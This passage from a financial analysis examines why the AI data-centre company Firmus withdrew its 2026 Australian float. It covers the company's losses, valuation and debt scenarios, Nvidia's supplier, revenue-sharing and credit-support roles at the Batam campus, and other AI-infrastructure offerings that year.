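### What the accounts show

According to Sean's summary of its audited accounts, Firmus lost US$68.2 million on revenue of US$50.8 million in the year to June 2026. At A$11 a share, the listing would have valued the company at about 600 times that revenue, compared with about 200 times when private investors bought in August.

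These startling ratios are not very informative, because Firmus's largest site contributed almost nothing to the year's revenue. Nearly all the revenue came from Asia, where Firmus had about 4 MW running in Singapore. If those 4 MW produced all US$50.8 million, they earned nearly US$13 million a megawatt. Firmus's forecast for Batam works out at US$11.6 million to US$13.9 million a megawatt each year. The company may therefore already have been earning about as much rent per megawatt as it expected from its biggest project, although some of the revenue may have come from other services.

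Firmus was still losing money and expected to lose more. Reuters reported a forecast loss of US$77 million for the six months to December 2026, more than Firmus had lost in the whole previous year. The Bull reported the figure as A$77 million, or about US$54 million. Reuters is probably right because the accounts are in US dollars, but Firmus was losing money faster on either figure.

The forecast covers the first half-year in which Melbourne could make a real difference. At Batam's rate, six months' rent on 42 MW would be US$240 million to US$290 million, about five times what Firmus had earned in the previous 12 months. Rent from Melbourne may have started too late in the half-year to come close to that. Opening the site also adds costs, because a company starts depreciating its chips once they are in use. Whatever the reason, a fund manager deciding in October had not yet seen a half-year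 in which a large site made Firmus profitable.

Firmus's loss of US$77 million was tiny beside its valuation of US$30.6 billion, and investors often accept much bigger losses from fast-growing companies, but it mattered because Firmus had few other results to show. Only 46 MW of its roughly 911 MW of current and planned capacity was running, so buyers had to judge the other 95 per cent from contracts and building plans.

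### Whether the sites add up to the price

Merlon's objection already takes into account the planned sites as well as the running ones, so pointing to growth doesn't answer it. One way to test the objection is to compare the price with the cost of building all seven sites.

Information Age puts the cost of the five new sites at $51 billion, probably in Australian dollars. That would be about US$35.5 billion, or US$41 million a megawatt, which is close to the estimate for Melbourne. With about US$1.8 billion for the two sites already running, the total is roughly US$37 billion.

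At A$11 a share, the enterprise value was about US$60 billion. Buyers in the float would have valued the finished business at about US$23 billion more than it would cost to build. A signed contract from Meta makes a hall full of chips worth more, which could justify some of that premium, and part of it could have been for sites that Firmus had not announced. But the company had lost CDC as its partner for most of its planned expansion in Australia, which made those later sites less certain.

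Whether the premium was reasonable depends on what Firmus meant by earnings of US$5 billion a year, which would be a return of about 13.5 per cent on sites costing US$37 billion. If Firmus had already deducted the falling value of its chips from those earnings, this is a good return and the sites could well be worth more than they cost.

But if the US$5 billion was EBITDA, as is more likely, the cost of replacing the chips still has to be deducted. Suppose US$20 billion of the US$37 billion went on chips and servers that lasted six years. Replacing them would cost an average of US$3.3 billion a year, leaving US$1.7 billion, a return of less than 5 per cent. Investors can often earn that much from government bonds with far less risk. On these assumptions, Merlon was right, and the sites would not justify even their building cost unless Firmus could replace its chips more cheaply or charge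 higher rents.

### US$30 billion of borrowing

Firmus planned to borrow US$30 billion, which would have covered about 85 per cent of the cost of the five new sites. Even if the US$10 billion facility led by Blackstone counted towards that total, the company still had to arrange US$20 billion.

Lenders usually compare a company's debt with its EBITDA. Morningstar's ratio of six comes from dividing US$30 billion of debt by US$5 billion of EBITDA, but those earnings might be five years away. Firmus would have to borrow much of the money while it was still building, so for part of that time its debt would be a far larger multiple of its actual earnings.

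At an assumed interest rate of 8 per cent, US$30 billion of debt would cost US$2.4 billion a year, almost half the forecast earnings. If earnings were only US$4 billion, interest would take 60 per cent of them, and the debt would be seven and a half times earnings. Firmus would then have less cash to buy new chips, and its lenders would have more reason to worry.

The speed at which Firmus's valuation rose gives some support to Morningstar's other point, about a boom. The company was worth A$1.85 billion in September 2025 and sought a valuation of A$43.7 billion 13 months later. Much of that rise came with new capital and large contracts, so it does not prove that investors had lost their judgement. But the last part of the rise was sudden. On 14 September 2026 Dina reported that Firmus would seek up to US$5 billion at a valuation "above $10.5bn". Seventeen days later the company set a price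 that valued it at US$30.6 billion. Between those dates it had signed Meta's South-East Asian contract, but it did not publish the contract's size, so fund managers could not easily tell how much of the increase the contract justified.

### What the forecast would be worth today

A hypothetical calculation shows how optimistic investors had to be to pay A$11. If Firmus does earn US$5 billion a year in five years' time, and investors value the whole business at 15 times earnings, it would be worth US$75 billion. Lenders would have a claim to US$30 billion of that, leaving US$45 billion for shareholders.

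If Firmus is worth US$45 billion in 2031, a buyer who wants a return of 12 per cent a year would pay at most about US$25.5 billion for it in 2026, because that sum would grow to US$45 billion in five years at that rate. This is some US$5 billion less than Firmus was asking.

| Annual earnings in five years | Multiple of earnings | Value of the business | Left after US$30 billion of debt | Shareholders' value today |
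|---|---|---|---|---|
| US$5 billion | 15 | US$75 billion | US$45 billion | US$25.5 billion |
| US$5 billion | 10 | US$50 billion | US$20 billion | US$11.3 billion |
| US$5 billion | About 17 | US$84 billion | US$54 billion | US$30.6 billion |
| US$4 billion | 15 | US$60 billion | US$30 billion | US$17 billion |
| US$4 billion | 10 | US$40 billion | US$10 billion | US$5.7 billion |

A valuation of US$25.5 billion equals about A$9.20 a share, close to the A$9 that the team running the float reportedly considered when orders were poor. At 10 times earnings, the shares are worth only slightly more than investors paid in August. To justify A$11, investors in 2031 would have to pay about 17 times earnings.

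On the same numbers, a buyer at A$11 could expect to earn about 8 per cent a year if Firmus were valued at 15 times earnings, with US$30.6 billion growing to US$45 billion. That is a low return for backing a company that had to increase its running capacity 20-fold and borrow US$30 billion. At 10 times earnings, the buyer would lose about 8 per cent a year even if Firmus met its forecast in full.

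Fifteen times earnings is also a generous multiple for this business. The Business Times' *Australia's AI startup Firmus and Singapore-based DayOne to build Indonesia data centre* (2026) reported that Batam's US$25–30 billion would come during the first six years of the partnership with Nvidia. Much of that period would be over by 2031, so someone buying the shares then would be paying mainly for whatever rent Firmus could get next, from ageing chips or new ones it had yet to buy. The multiple makes sense only if that buyer expects customers to renew at good prices.

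### How debt magnifies a shortfall

At 15 times earnings, a 20 per cent fall in earnings cuts the value of the business by US$15 billion, from US$75 billion to US$60 billion. The lenders are still owed US$30 billion, so the value of the shares falls by a third, from US$45 billion to US$30 billion.

The effect is stronger at a lower multiple because debt makes up more of the company's value. At 10 times earnings, the same 20 per cent shortfall halves the value of the shares. The shares become worthless if earnings fall to US$3 billion, compared with US$2 billion at 15 times earnings.

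Debt magnifies the effect of good news in the same way. If Firmus earned US$6 billion instead of US$5 billion, its shares would be worth about US$34 billion today at 15 times earnings, more than the company was asking. This may help explain why Blackwattle was reluctant to bet against a company it did not want to own. The usual way to bet against a share is to borrow it, sell it and hope to buy it back for less. Another large contract from a company such as Meta could raise the price sharply and leave the borrower with a heavy loss.

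### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that Firmus still owes the full US$30 billion after five years. If it had repaid US$10 billion by then, or had earned and kept that much cash, shareholders would have US$55 billion at 15 times earnings, worth about US$31 billion today, which would be enough to justify the price. It would be hard to find the US$10 billion, because the new sites were due to open over two years and interest would take a large part of their early income.

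However, Firmus may need the same cash to replace its chips, which would leave less to repay lenders. If the US$5 billion is EBITDA, Firmus could reach it in 2031 with equipment that was nearly worn out. Investors would then have to deduct the cost of replacements or pay a lower multiple.

The calculation also does not allow for new shares. If Firmus overspent and had to issue a fifth more shares to cover the cost, existing shareholders' combined stake would shrink by a sixth. At 15 times earnings, that stake would be worth about US$21 billion today instead of US$25.5 billion. New shares would do less harm if the money paid for additional sites that earned a good return.

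If the forecast earnings arrived in six years instead of five, today's value at 15 times earnings would also fall, from US$25.5 billion to US$22.8 billion, before counting the extra year's interest.

### How much had to go right

Katana's doubts are about how these risks combine. Firmus had to finish five sites in three countries within 24 months and borrow far more than it ever had, and its customers had to stay solvent enough to pay. Success at one of these would not make up for failure at another. For example, a finished hall in Malaysia would earn nothing if Firmus had no money for the chips.

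If each of the five sites had an 80 per cent chance of opening on time, and the chances were independent, the probability of all five doing so would be only about 33 per cent. The chances are in fact linked, because the sites share a management team, a chip supplier and a need for money. This makes it more likely that all five open on time, but also that several run late together. The failed float was one such shared problem. By late October, company records filed with the regulator had put billions of dollars of chip purchases in doubt, according to Cedar News' *Scrapped Firmus float casts doubt on billions in AI data centre builds* (2026).

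A short-term trade would have avoided most of these risks. Index funds would probably have had to buy Firmus shares soon after listing, so a fund manager could hope to sell to them at a profit long before anyone knew whether Batam would open on time. Katana could therefore think the company too risky to hold for five years and still see a case for owning it briefly.

The weakness in that trade was that owners could have sold 58 per cent of existing shares from the first day. Those 1.9 billion or so shares were worth some A$21 billion at the float price, three times the size of the float. Investors who had bought in August had large gains, and if many of them had sold, their selling could easily have outweighed the buying by index funds.

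The Bull also reported that many outsiders felt they were being asked to pay a premium so that the old shareholders could sell. Roughly half the new shares were reportedly reserved for existing investors who wanted to add to their holdings. That does not support the complaint, because those investors would be buying at A$11 like everyone else, and their money would go to Firmus. If existing investors really had committed to half the offer, the banks needed only about A$3.6 billion from newcomers. Their failure to raise it at A$11 would be stronger evidence that outsiders thought the price too high.

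### Opposition in Tasmania

The Queenslander reported that both of Firmus's planned sites in Tasmania had met community opposition by the time of the float. One was St Leonards in Launceston, where building had already begun. Talevski, the Webull executive who had said there was no demand for the float, warned that the growing backlash against data centres could make them harder to build than investors had thought.

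Opponents can hurt a project's owner without stopping the project. Planning authorities can take longer over a contested proposal, or approve it with conditions that require a redesign. Each month of delay postpones the rent. St Leonards was already running late, though there is no good evidence that residents caused that delay.

The possible loss also depends on when a project runs into trouble. St Leonards would supply 84 of the 911 MW, or about 9 per cent. If it earned a similar share of the US$5 billion, losing that income after Firmus had spent all the borrowed money would cut the value of the shares by about 15 per cent, in the calculation at 15 times earnings. The site would cost about US$3.3 billion at Melbourne's rate. If the project stopped before Firmus had bought the chips, the company could keep most of that money, and the loss would be much smaller. The second Tasmanian site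 was at an earlier stage, so opposition there put less of Firmus's money at risk.

Most of the planned capacity was in Indonesia and Malaysia, which Tasmanian objectors could not affect. Their opposition was a reason to pay somewhat less for Firmus, but it could hardly explain a gap of several billion dollars between the company's asking price and what investors would pay.

Goodman Group, the company Blackwattle preferred, had just had the same problem. Weisenberger (2026), in *AI data centre frenzy*, describes how a community of 374 residents stopped Goodman from building a A$1.2 billion data centre close to their homes in Lane Cove, a suburb of Sydney. But Goodman planned to build in another suburb instead, and it has rent from a large portfolio of existing property while it waits. Firmus had promised customers capacity by particular dates and had only two running sites to support it.

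### Do young infrastructure companies always look expensive?

Firmus's supporters can reasonably reply to much of this that a toll road or a power station also takes years of heavy spending before it earns anything. Even an excellent project looks far too expensive if it is judged by its revenue halfway through construction, so investors have to judge it by what it will earn when it is finished.

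This answers the comparison with last year's revenue. If Firmus would bring in US$14 billion a year with all seven sites running, its enterprise value of US$60 billion was only about four times that revenue, not hundreds of times. The August investors evidently accepted this argument, since they paid 200 times revenue for their shares. But the argument does not address the valuation calculation, which already assumes that Firmus finishes its sites and earns everything it forecast. Even on those assumptions, the shares are worth less than A$11 unless investors accept a return below 12 per cent or pay more than 15 times earnings.

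Firmus was also at an unusually early stage for a company of its size. The Bull compares it with NextDC, an established Australian company that rents out data-centre space. About 25 per cent of NextDC's capacity is online, compared with about 5 per cent of the capacity Firmus had sold. To complete their plans, NextDC would have to multiply its running capacity by four and Firmus by 20. The two percentages may measure capacity slightly differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

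A deeper problem with comparing Firmus to a toll road is that a road can lose money for several years and then collect tolls for decades, while Firmus puts much of its money into chips that may earn good rents for only five or six years. A chip with a six-year life loses a sixth of that life if it sits unused for a year, compared with a fortieth for a finished road with a 40-year life. NextDC is more like a toll road, because its buildings last a long time and its customers generally bring their own computers.

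## Paying for chips before customers pay, and Nvidia's several roles

Firmus needed the money from the float soon. A neocloud has to pay for its chips months before it earns any rent from them. Signing more customers worsens the cash shortage, because each new contract means another order for chips. Firmus has committed to buying US$8.3 billion of chips for Batam, its planned campus in Indonesia. Citing the company's audited accounts, Sean reports that up to US$550 million of prepayments fall due by December 2026.

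### From the order to the first rent

Suppose a neocloud orders 10,000 chips at US$49,000 each. It pays a deposit of US$34 million with the order and the other US$456 million on delivery, then spends three months installing and testing the machines. The customer pays US$3 an hour for each chip, or about US$22 million a month. Electricity, space and interest cost US$8 million a month.

| Month | What happens | Cash in or out | Running total |
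|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Order | US$34 million out | –US$34 million |
| 6 | Delivery | US$456 million out | –US$490 million |
| 6 to 9 | Installation, with interest at 8 per cent | US$10 million out | –US$500 million |
| 9 to 21 | First year of rent, after costs | US$168 million in | –US$332 million |
| 21 to 45 | Two more years of rent, after costs | US$336 million in | About zero |

This is a good business if the chips last six years, because the neocloud recovers its money after three years of rent. But it needs US$500 million up front. If it wins a similar customer every six months, it will spend US$980 million a year on chips while the first batch brings in US$168 million.

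If the hall opens six months late, the neocloud pays another US$20 million in interest.

The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia* quoted Firmus's co-chief executive, Tim Rosenfield, as saying in June that volatility in AI shares was "largely irrelevant" to how the company was building its business, which relied on customer demand and contracts. A fall in share prices does not release a customer from a contract, but Firmus also relied on investors and lenders to pay for the chips. Less than four months later, it blamed market volatility for the failure of the float.

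### The Batam agreement

At 360 MW, Batam makes up about 40 per cent of Firmus's running and planned capacity. Firmus announced the terms in June as part of a partnership with Nvidia that runs through 2034. The agreement covers up to 170,000 AI accelerators (the chips) over 2027 and 2028, some from Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell generation and others from the newer Vera-Rubin. Melbourne needs 42 MW for about 18,400 chips. At that rate, Batam's 360 MW would run about 158,000, so 170,000 is roughly what the campus can hold, though "up to" allows for a smaller order.

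Firmus is developing the Batam campus with DayOne, a data-centre company based in Singapore. The Next Web describes the campus as multi-tenant, meaning many customers will share it, while Firmus's Australian projects are for giant technology companies. Most of Batam's customers would be "AI-natives", young companies whose products depend on AI. Firmus has not named them.

Nvidia earns what the announcement calls "standard product revenue" by selling Firmus the chips for the campus, and it also takes a share of the rent on the capacity it supports. Firmus did not publish the percentage. In return, Nvidia provides credit support, a promise to bear some of the loss if customers do not pay.

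Firmus expects US$25 billion to US$30 billion from Batam over six years. If all 170,000 chips ran for the whole period, that would come to US$2.80 to US$3.36 per chip per hour. Because the chips will arrive in stages, customers must have agreed to pay more than that, unless Firmus is counting on some of the chips staying in service after the six years.

Firmus has to buy the chips for Batam, and Nvidia's share of the rent comes on top of their price. Firmus's own terms include ordinary chip sales, and W.Media's *Firmus & DayOne to co-develop 360MW Nvidia AI factory in Batam* (2026) also reports that Firmus will buy the chips. The US$8.3 billion commitment in the accounts confirms this. The Next Web, however, says that Nvidia's programme for such campuses shares revenue "rather than requiring upfront purchase". If that were true of Batam, Firmus would have no large bill to pay before the rent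 arrived.

Once customers start paying rent, Firmus has to use it to cover its running costs, pay its lenders and give Nvidia its share. Sean thinks Nvidia, the landlords and the builders get their money first, and Firmus earns its margin last, from 2027 onwards.

### How Firmus planned to pay US$8.3 billion

If the US$8.3 billion commitment covers all 170,000 chips, each costs about US$49,000. Melbourne cost an estimated US$87,000 a chip, including the building and cooling. Chips could plausibly make up a little over half the cost of a site, so the commitment may well cover the chips for the whole campus. If it covers only the first deliveries, Firmus will have to find more money later.

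The prepayments are less than 7 per cent of the commitment but 11 times Firmus's revenue in the year to June. They are about a quarter of the US$2 billion it raised in August. If most of that money was still in the bank, Firmus could make the December payments without a float, but it could not cover the remaining US$7.75 billion that way.

In September, Firmus had a plausible plan to cover the rest. It was seeking a debt package of around US$7.5 billion, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed AI company Firmus mulls US$1.5 billion bond offering after shelving IPO* (2026), and it planned to spend about US$3.1 billion from the float on servers. The total of US$10.6 billion would have paid for the Batam chips and left some money for other sites.

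Losing the float probably also made it harder to borrow. Lenders want shareholders to pay for part of a project and take the first losses. If lenders will fund 70 per cent of a purchase, for example, US$3.1 billion from shareholders would support about US$7.2 billion of loans, while US$1 billion would support only about US$2.3 billion.

Many of the young companies at Batam would presumably not count as "blue-chip" customers for the Blackstone-led loan facility. Nvidia's credit support was meant to make up for that.

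### Four ways for Nvidia to gain or lose

| Nvidia's role | What it gains | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The price of the chips | Later orders, if Firmus runs out of money |
| Shareholder | Any rise in the value of Firmus | The money it paid for its shares |
| Revenue sharer | Part of the rent on supported capacity | That income, if the rent stops |
| Credit supporter | Chip sales that lenders might not otherwise fund | Some of the rent that customers fail to pay |

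Nvidia might have bought more of Firmus in the float. The Business Times' *Data centre operator Firmus said to plan allocating half of IPO* (2026) reported that reserving half the shares for existing investors would allow Nvidia and Blackstone to increase their stakes.

Other backers also had more than one interest. Blackstone both lent to Firmus and owned shares in it. Coatue also backs DayOne, according to W.Media, so it stood to gain from Batam through both companies. Investors often have such overlapping interests in an industry they know well, and these can help a difficult project get started. But their share purchases are weaker evidence of what Firmus was worth than a purchase by a fund with no other stake in its success.

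### The argument over supplier financing

In vendor financing, a supplier helps its customers pay for its goods. An article on the website of the Australian fund manager Montgomery, *6 billion hype or structural risk inside the Firmus ASX listing*, calls Nvidia's relationship with Firmus "venture-led vendor financing" and lists it among the company's "financial acrobatics". The article probably predates the Batam agreement, under which Nvidia also shares revenue and provides credit support, because the $6 billion in the title matches Firmus's valuation in late 2025.

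Critics worry that such arrangements can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose Nvidia buys US$100 million of shares in a neocloud, which borrows US$300 million and spends the full US$400 million on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports US$400 million of sales, even if few people ever use the chips. Other investors see the rising sales, conclude that AI developers need much more computing power, and put money into more neoclouds, which order more chips.

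Some of Nvidia's investment in Firmus has very likely returned to Nvidia in this way. Nvidia took part in the US$505 million round in April, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Backed Data Center Builder Firmus Raises $505 Million* (2026) reported that the money would go towards deploying hardware based on forthcoming Nvidia technology.

But share purchases are too small to explain an order as large as Batam's US$8.3 billion. All investors together put about US$3 billion into Firmus's four announced private rounds. Even if Nvidia had provided all of it, that would have paid for only 37 per cent of the order. Most of the rest has to come from lenders, so the credit support matters much more than the share purchases, because it may persuade them to lend billions.

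Rosenfield defends the deal by saying it gives good young companies a chance to compete. He told Reuters, as quoted by W.Media, that Firmus had worked out how to "close the gap" between newer companies and large ones, which get cheap finance because of their "great credit ratings".

A two-year-old company may have plenty of paying users but no credit history, and a bank may refuse to lend to Firmus against that company's promise to pay rent until 2032. Nvidia's backing makes the promise safer. If it cut the interest on US$4 billion of debt from 12 per cent to 8 per cent, Firmus would save US$160 million a year and could pass some of that on in lower rents. Because Nvidia sells chips across the industry, it may also be a better judge than a bank of which young companies will last.

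Both sides could be partly right, because a company can have real users and still be unable to rent 5,000 chips without the chipmaker's help.

### Who loses if a customer cannot pay

The terms of the credit support would show how far Nvidia trusts Batam's customers. Suppose a customer goes bankrupt owing US$100 million in rent. If Nvidia has to cover the first US$80 million, it has a strong reason to check customers carefully before supporting them. If Firmus and its lenders must lose US$80 million before Nvidia pays anything, Nvidia risks only US$20 million and has already collected the price of the chips, so it has less reason to be careful. Firmus has not published the limit on Nvidia's promise or said who takes the first loss.

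A generous promise by Nvidia to cover losses would support only part of the defence. It would be good evidence that Nvidia believed in the customers. But if Nvidia covered nearly all the losses, lenders would be relying mainly on Nvidia's ability to pay, and outsiders could learn little from the chip order about what the customers could afford by themselves.

It would therefore help to know where Firmus's customers get the money for their rent. If an AI company pays from its users' subscriptions, people already want its product, whereas paying from its latest funding round shows only that investors hope people will. If Nvidia was among those investors, its money would also be helping to pay the rent, and the critics would have a much stronger case.

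Figures for how much customers use their chips would also help. Firmus's revenue does not reflect use, because take-or-pay customers owe the same rent for idle machines. Nvidia's income might be a better guide, since Firmus describes it as "usage-linked". If that income does depend on use, and not just on the rent customers owe, a low figure would be an early sign that customers had reserved more computing than they needed.

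The dispute matters less at Firmus's sites outside Batam. Meta and OpenAI signed for capacity at other sites, and Firmus has not announced Nvidia credit support for either contract. Critics can still point out that Nvidia is a shareholder in the whole company, but doubts about customers who need Nvidia's guarantee apply mainly to Batam.

### The search for private money

Firmus turned to private investors on the day it withdrew its listing, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus scraps US$5 billion Australian IPO on poor demand* (2026). Later in October, The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus* reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars.

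That would replace only a small part of the float, since even US$900 million is less than a fifth of the US$5 billion Firmus had wanted. It would be enough for the December prepayments, but if Firmus used it for them, the money would go straight back to Nvidia. This would be the clearest example yet of what the critics describe. It could still make commercial sense for Nvidia, which would be spending a few hundred million dollars to protect an order worth US$8.3 billion. Because Nvidia has that order to protect, its investment would be weaker evidence of the value of Firmus's shares than one by an investor with nothing to sell.

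The existing shareholders could also have provided more money. About US$2.5 billion of shares, half the float, was reserved for them. If they had been willing to pay A$11 a share, Firmus could have tried to sell them those shares privately. After October they had good reason to ask for a lower price, because they knew that other investors had refused to pay A$11 and that the company had bills to meet.

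### Borrowing on a smaller scale

By late November Firmus was discussing a debt package of up to about US$4 billion with banks and investors, little more than half its September target. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that around US$1.5 billion could come from a bond that Firmus might issue by the end of 2026. Morgan Stanley, one of the four banks that had run the float, was leading the deal. Most of the money would buy Grace-Blackwell generation GB300 chips for Batam.

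The package would consist of senior debt, which the borrower must repay first if it gets into trouble, and mezzanine debt, which comes next and normally pays more interest. The senior debt would be the bond and a separate bank loan, with equal claims on the assets. If Firmus had US$3 billion of senior debt and US$1 billion of mezzanine debt, and the Batam project failed and its assets sold for US$2.4 billion, senior lenders would recover 80 cents in the dollar, while mezzanine lenders and shareholders would get nothing.

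At least two international rating firms had reportedly rated the proposed bond BBB, which is investment grade. This is surprisingly good for a loss-making company with two running sites. The firms probably relied more on the contracts behind the bond and on Nvidia's support, whose terms they would normally have seen, than on Firmus's past results. The rating is therefore some evidence that Nvidia's promise has substantial value.

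Investors seem to have been more cautious. The bond would yield around 8 per cent, and the loan would cost about 3.25 percentage points more than a US dollar benchmark rate. Investment-grade companies usually pay a much smaller margin. Lenders may have worried about construction, the short life of the chips, or customers they knew little about.

Interest of 8 per cent on US$1.5 billion is US$120 million a year, more than twice Firmus's revenue in the year to June. Firmus could easily afford that once Batam is full, because its committed customers would then pay at least US$4.2 billion a year. The danger is in the months before the machines are running and those customers start paying.

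Both the bond and the loan would last 69 months, slightly less than the six years of committed rent that Firmus has forecast. Lenders could therefore hope to be repaid before depending on customers to renew.

### Bonus shares after 30 November

Firmus presumably also now owes bonus shares to some of its investors. According to Sean, they were entitled to the shares if the company had not floated by 30 November 2026, and it had no offer under way a week before that date.

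Bonus shares compensate private investors for having to wait longer before they can sell. Sean does not identify the investors or say how many shares they get. If the August investors, who bought about 19 per cent of the company, each received one extra share for every ten they held, their stake would rise to about 20.5 per cent, and everyone else's would fall from 81 to 79.5 per cent. The August investors would have effectively paid 9 per cent less for each share.

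The deadline gave Firmus another reason to list in October. Trading was to begin on 23 October, more than five weeks before the bonus shares fell due, which left little time for a second attempt if the first failed. When the board rejected the terms on offer, it was probably also accepting the dilution from the bonus shares. If the bonus was as small as in the example, it would have cost other shareholders much less than selling 645 million new shares at A$8.25 instead of A$11.

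### Which sites can go ahead

Firmus was still trying to finance the Batam chips a month after Cedar News reported doubts about its chip purchases, so it had not given up on the project. At US$49,000 per chip, US$4 billion would buy about 82,000, nearly half of the maximum order. Firmus does not need all the chips at once, and rent from the first half could help it borrow for the second.

The opening date, in the first quarter of 2027, looks harder to keep. If Firmus issues the bond at the end of December, it will have three months at most to receive the chips the bond pays for and get them working. It could still open a small part of the campus on time, especially if it has already bought some chips with the August money.

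Firmus could also ask Nvidia for more time to pay. Nvidia has more reason than most suppliers to agree, because cancelling the order and selling the chips to someone else would hurt its own investment in Firmus and give up its share of Batam's rent.

The Tasmanian and Malaysian sites may have to wait longer for money, because the new debt is mainly for Batam. According to W.Media, Rosenfield said in June that expanding in Indonesia would not delay the company's Australian plans. That was easier to promise when he could expect a float to help pay for both. Sites with customers such as Meta and OpenAI have one advantage over Batam, because Firmus can ask to draw on the Blackstone facility for them.

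Problems other than money could delay the programme. The Montgomery article warns that Firmus's liquid cooling needs specialised technicians, who are scarce worldwide. The Business Times notes that the United States is looking more closely at where advanced chips end up. That could matter in Batam, Indonesia, where Firmus wants to install American-designed chips for many customers it has not named. If Washington required checks on each customer, Firmus might have to pay interest on finished machines while it waited for permission to rent them out.

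## Whether the market had turned or only Firmus failed

Firmus's board blamed market volatility for the failure of the float. There are three other possible explanations: investors had tired of AI companies in general, so many AI companies were raising money that investors could be selective, or this offer was unattractive. Each leads to different predictions about share prices and other companies' offerings in the same weeks.

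| Explanation | Share prices should have | Other offerings should have |
|---|---|---|
| Market volatility | Fallen broadly before the bids closed | Struggled in most industries |
| Investors had tired of AI | Fallen much more at AI companies than elsewhere | Struggled at every kind of AI company |
| Too many AI offerings | Held up, or slipped a little | Succeeded for the strongest companies, while others cut prices or waited |
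| Firmus's offer was unattractive | Held up | Succeeded for companies similar to Firmus |

Firmus's order book closed on the morning of Thursday 8 October, so a fall in share prices after that cannot have put off the bidders. Later events can still show whether investors would put money into similar companies.

### Before the bids closed

On Monday 5 October, the banks running the float announced that orders far exceeded the shares on offer. By Wednesday, large American institutions, including existing shareholder Coatue, had reduced or withdrawn their orders, according to Colliander (2026, *Australiens största börsnotering på decennier sprack*).

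Share prices on Wall Street give little sign of volatility in those two days that could have scared these investors off. Nvidia rose for five trading days in a row up to Tuesday 6 October, when its market value came close to US$5.8 trillion, as 郑 (2026) reported for a Chinese financial news site in *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫*. The rival chipmaker AMD reached a record value the same day. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite, two of the main US share indices, also set records that week, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 345 Points as OpenAI Revenue Woes Weigh on Tech Stocks*.

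Sydney was 15 hours ahead of New York, so when the team running the float was reportedly considering a cut to A$9 on Wednesday night, New York had not yet opened for Wednesday's trading and the latest prices were Tuesday's record highs. New York shares fell on only one day before the book closed, and Nvidia ended that day about 1 per cent below Tuesday's peak.

The larger fall came in New York's trading on Thursday, which began after midnight in Sydney. The Nasdaq fell 1.3 per cent, the S&P 500 0.5 per cent and Nvidia 2.9 per cent after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at US$50 billion a year, US$20 billion less than earlier reports had suggested. The report was bad for Firmus, which was counting on OpenAI as the anchor customer for its Malaysian sites. The news may have influenced the board on Friday morning, but it came too late to explain the missing orders.

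Interest rates give the board's explanation more support. The yield on 30-year American government bonds reached a 24-year high that week, and Australia's central bank had raised its main rate to 4.60 per cent on 29 September, the highest since 2011. But Firmus set its price two days after the Australian increase, so its banks could have allowed for that increase.

Even a large rise in interest rates would explain only part of the reported price cuts. In the earlier calculation, Firmus's shares were worth US$25.5 billion to a buyer who wanted a return of 12 per cent a year. If that buyer wanted 13 per cent, and interest on US$30 billion of debt also rose by one percentage point, Firmus would pay an extra US$1.5 billion in interest over five years and its shares would be worth about US$23.6 billion, or 7 per cent less. The reported cuts to A$9 and A$8.25 were 18 and 25 per cent. Higher rates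 could reduce the shares' value further if they also made later investors pay a lower multiple of earnings, but the American institutions would have had to change their minds about that multiple between Monday and Wednesday.

### What other AI companies could raise

Firmus was the second very large data-centre float to fail in three weeks, according to 杨's article *英伟达支持的Firmus取消IPO，AI数据中心融资遇冷* on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, had paused its American float in late September. The US securities regulator had asked it further questions, and investors doubted its valuation of about US$60 billion and disliked its dependence on OpenAI. Another data-centre company, Accelevation, listed in the United States that month, but below its advertised price range, according to 李's article *Firmus IPO需求“遇冷”，AI数据中心IPO繁荣或已走到十字路口* on the same site.

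Data-centre companies could still raise money if they offered investors better terms. Nscale, Firmus's London competitor, raised US$3.36 billion through a convertible, a loan that the lender can either exchange for shares or have repaid. Buyers of ordinary shares have no right to repayment. JPMorgan, one of Firmus's joint lead managers, was meanwhile marketing a US$5 billion loan at about 11 per cent interest for Volta, a company building a data centre in Norway.

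On 13 October the Australian data-centre company AirTrunk put off the Singapore listing of a real estate investment trust, which owns buildings and passes most of the rent on to investors. Colliander reports a delay until early 2027, which AirTrunk blamed on falling chip shares and rising bond yields. Wallstreetcn called it a cancellation. AirTrunk is a large, established operator, so investors' caution extended beyond start-ups. However, the decision came four days after Firmus withdrew, and Firmus's failure may have contributed to it.

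A week later, an AI-infrastructure company floated in South Korea. Individual investors applied for 400 times the shares available to them, but the price fell 32 per cent on the first day, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Retail Investors Oversubscribed This AI IPO 400 Times. It Fell 32% Anyway*. As with Firmus's early orders, the applications were a poor guide to the price the shares would fetch.

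Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, raised US$81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, passing the record of US$75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. It sold its shares at US$83 each, above the expected range, as ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported. The shares closed their first day of trading at US$97.17, up 17 per cent, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

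| Company | Offering | Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelevation | US float | September | Completed below the price range |
| SB Energy | US float at a valuation of about US$60 billion | Late September | Paused |
| Nscale | US$3.36 billion convertible | By 9 October | Completed |
| Volta | US$5 billion loan at about 11 per cent | Early October | On sale to lenders |
| Firmus | US$4.94 billion float | 9 October | Withdrawn |
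| AirTrunk | Listing of a property trust in Singapore | 13 October | Postponed or cancelled |
| Korean AI-infrastructure company | Float | October | Completed; shares fell 32 per cent on the first day |
| DayOne | HK$1.86 billion (about US$240 million) bank loan | 5 November | Completed |
| DayOne | US float of up to about US$5 billion | Filed 5 October | Still planned on 10 November |
| Anthropic | US$81.3 billion float | 18–19 November | Completed above the range; shares rose 17 per cent on the first day |

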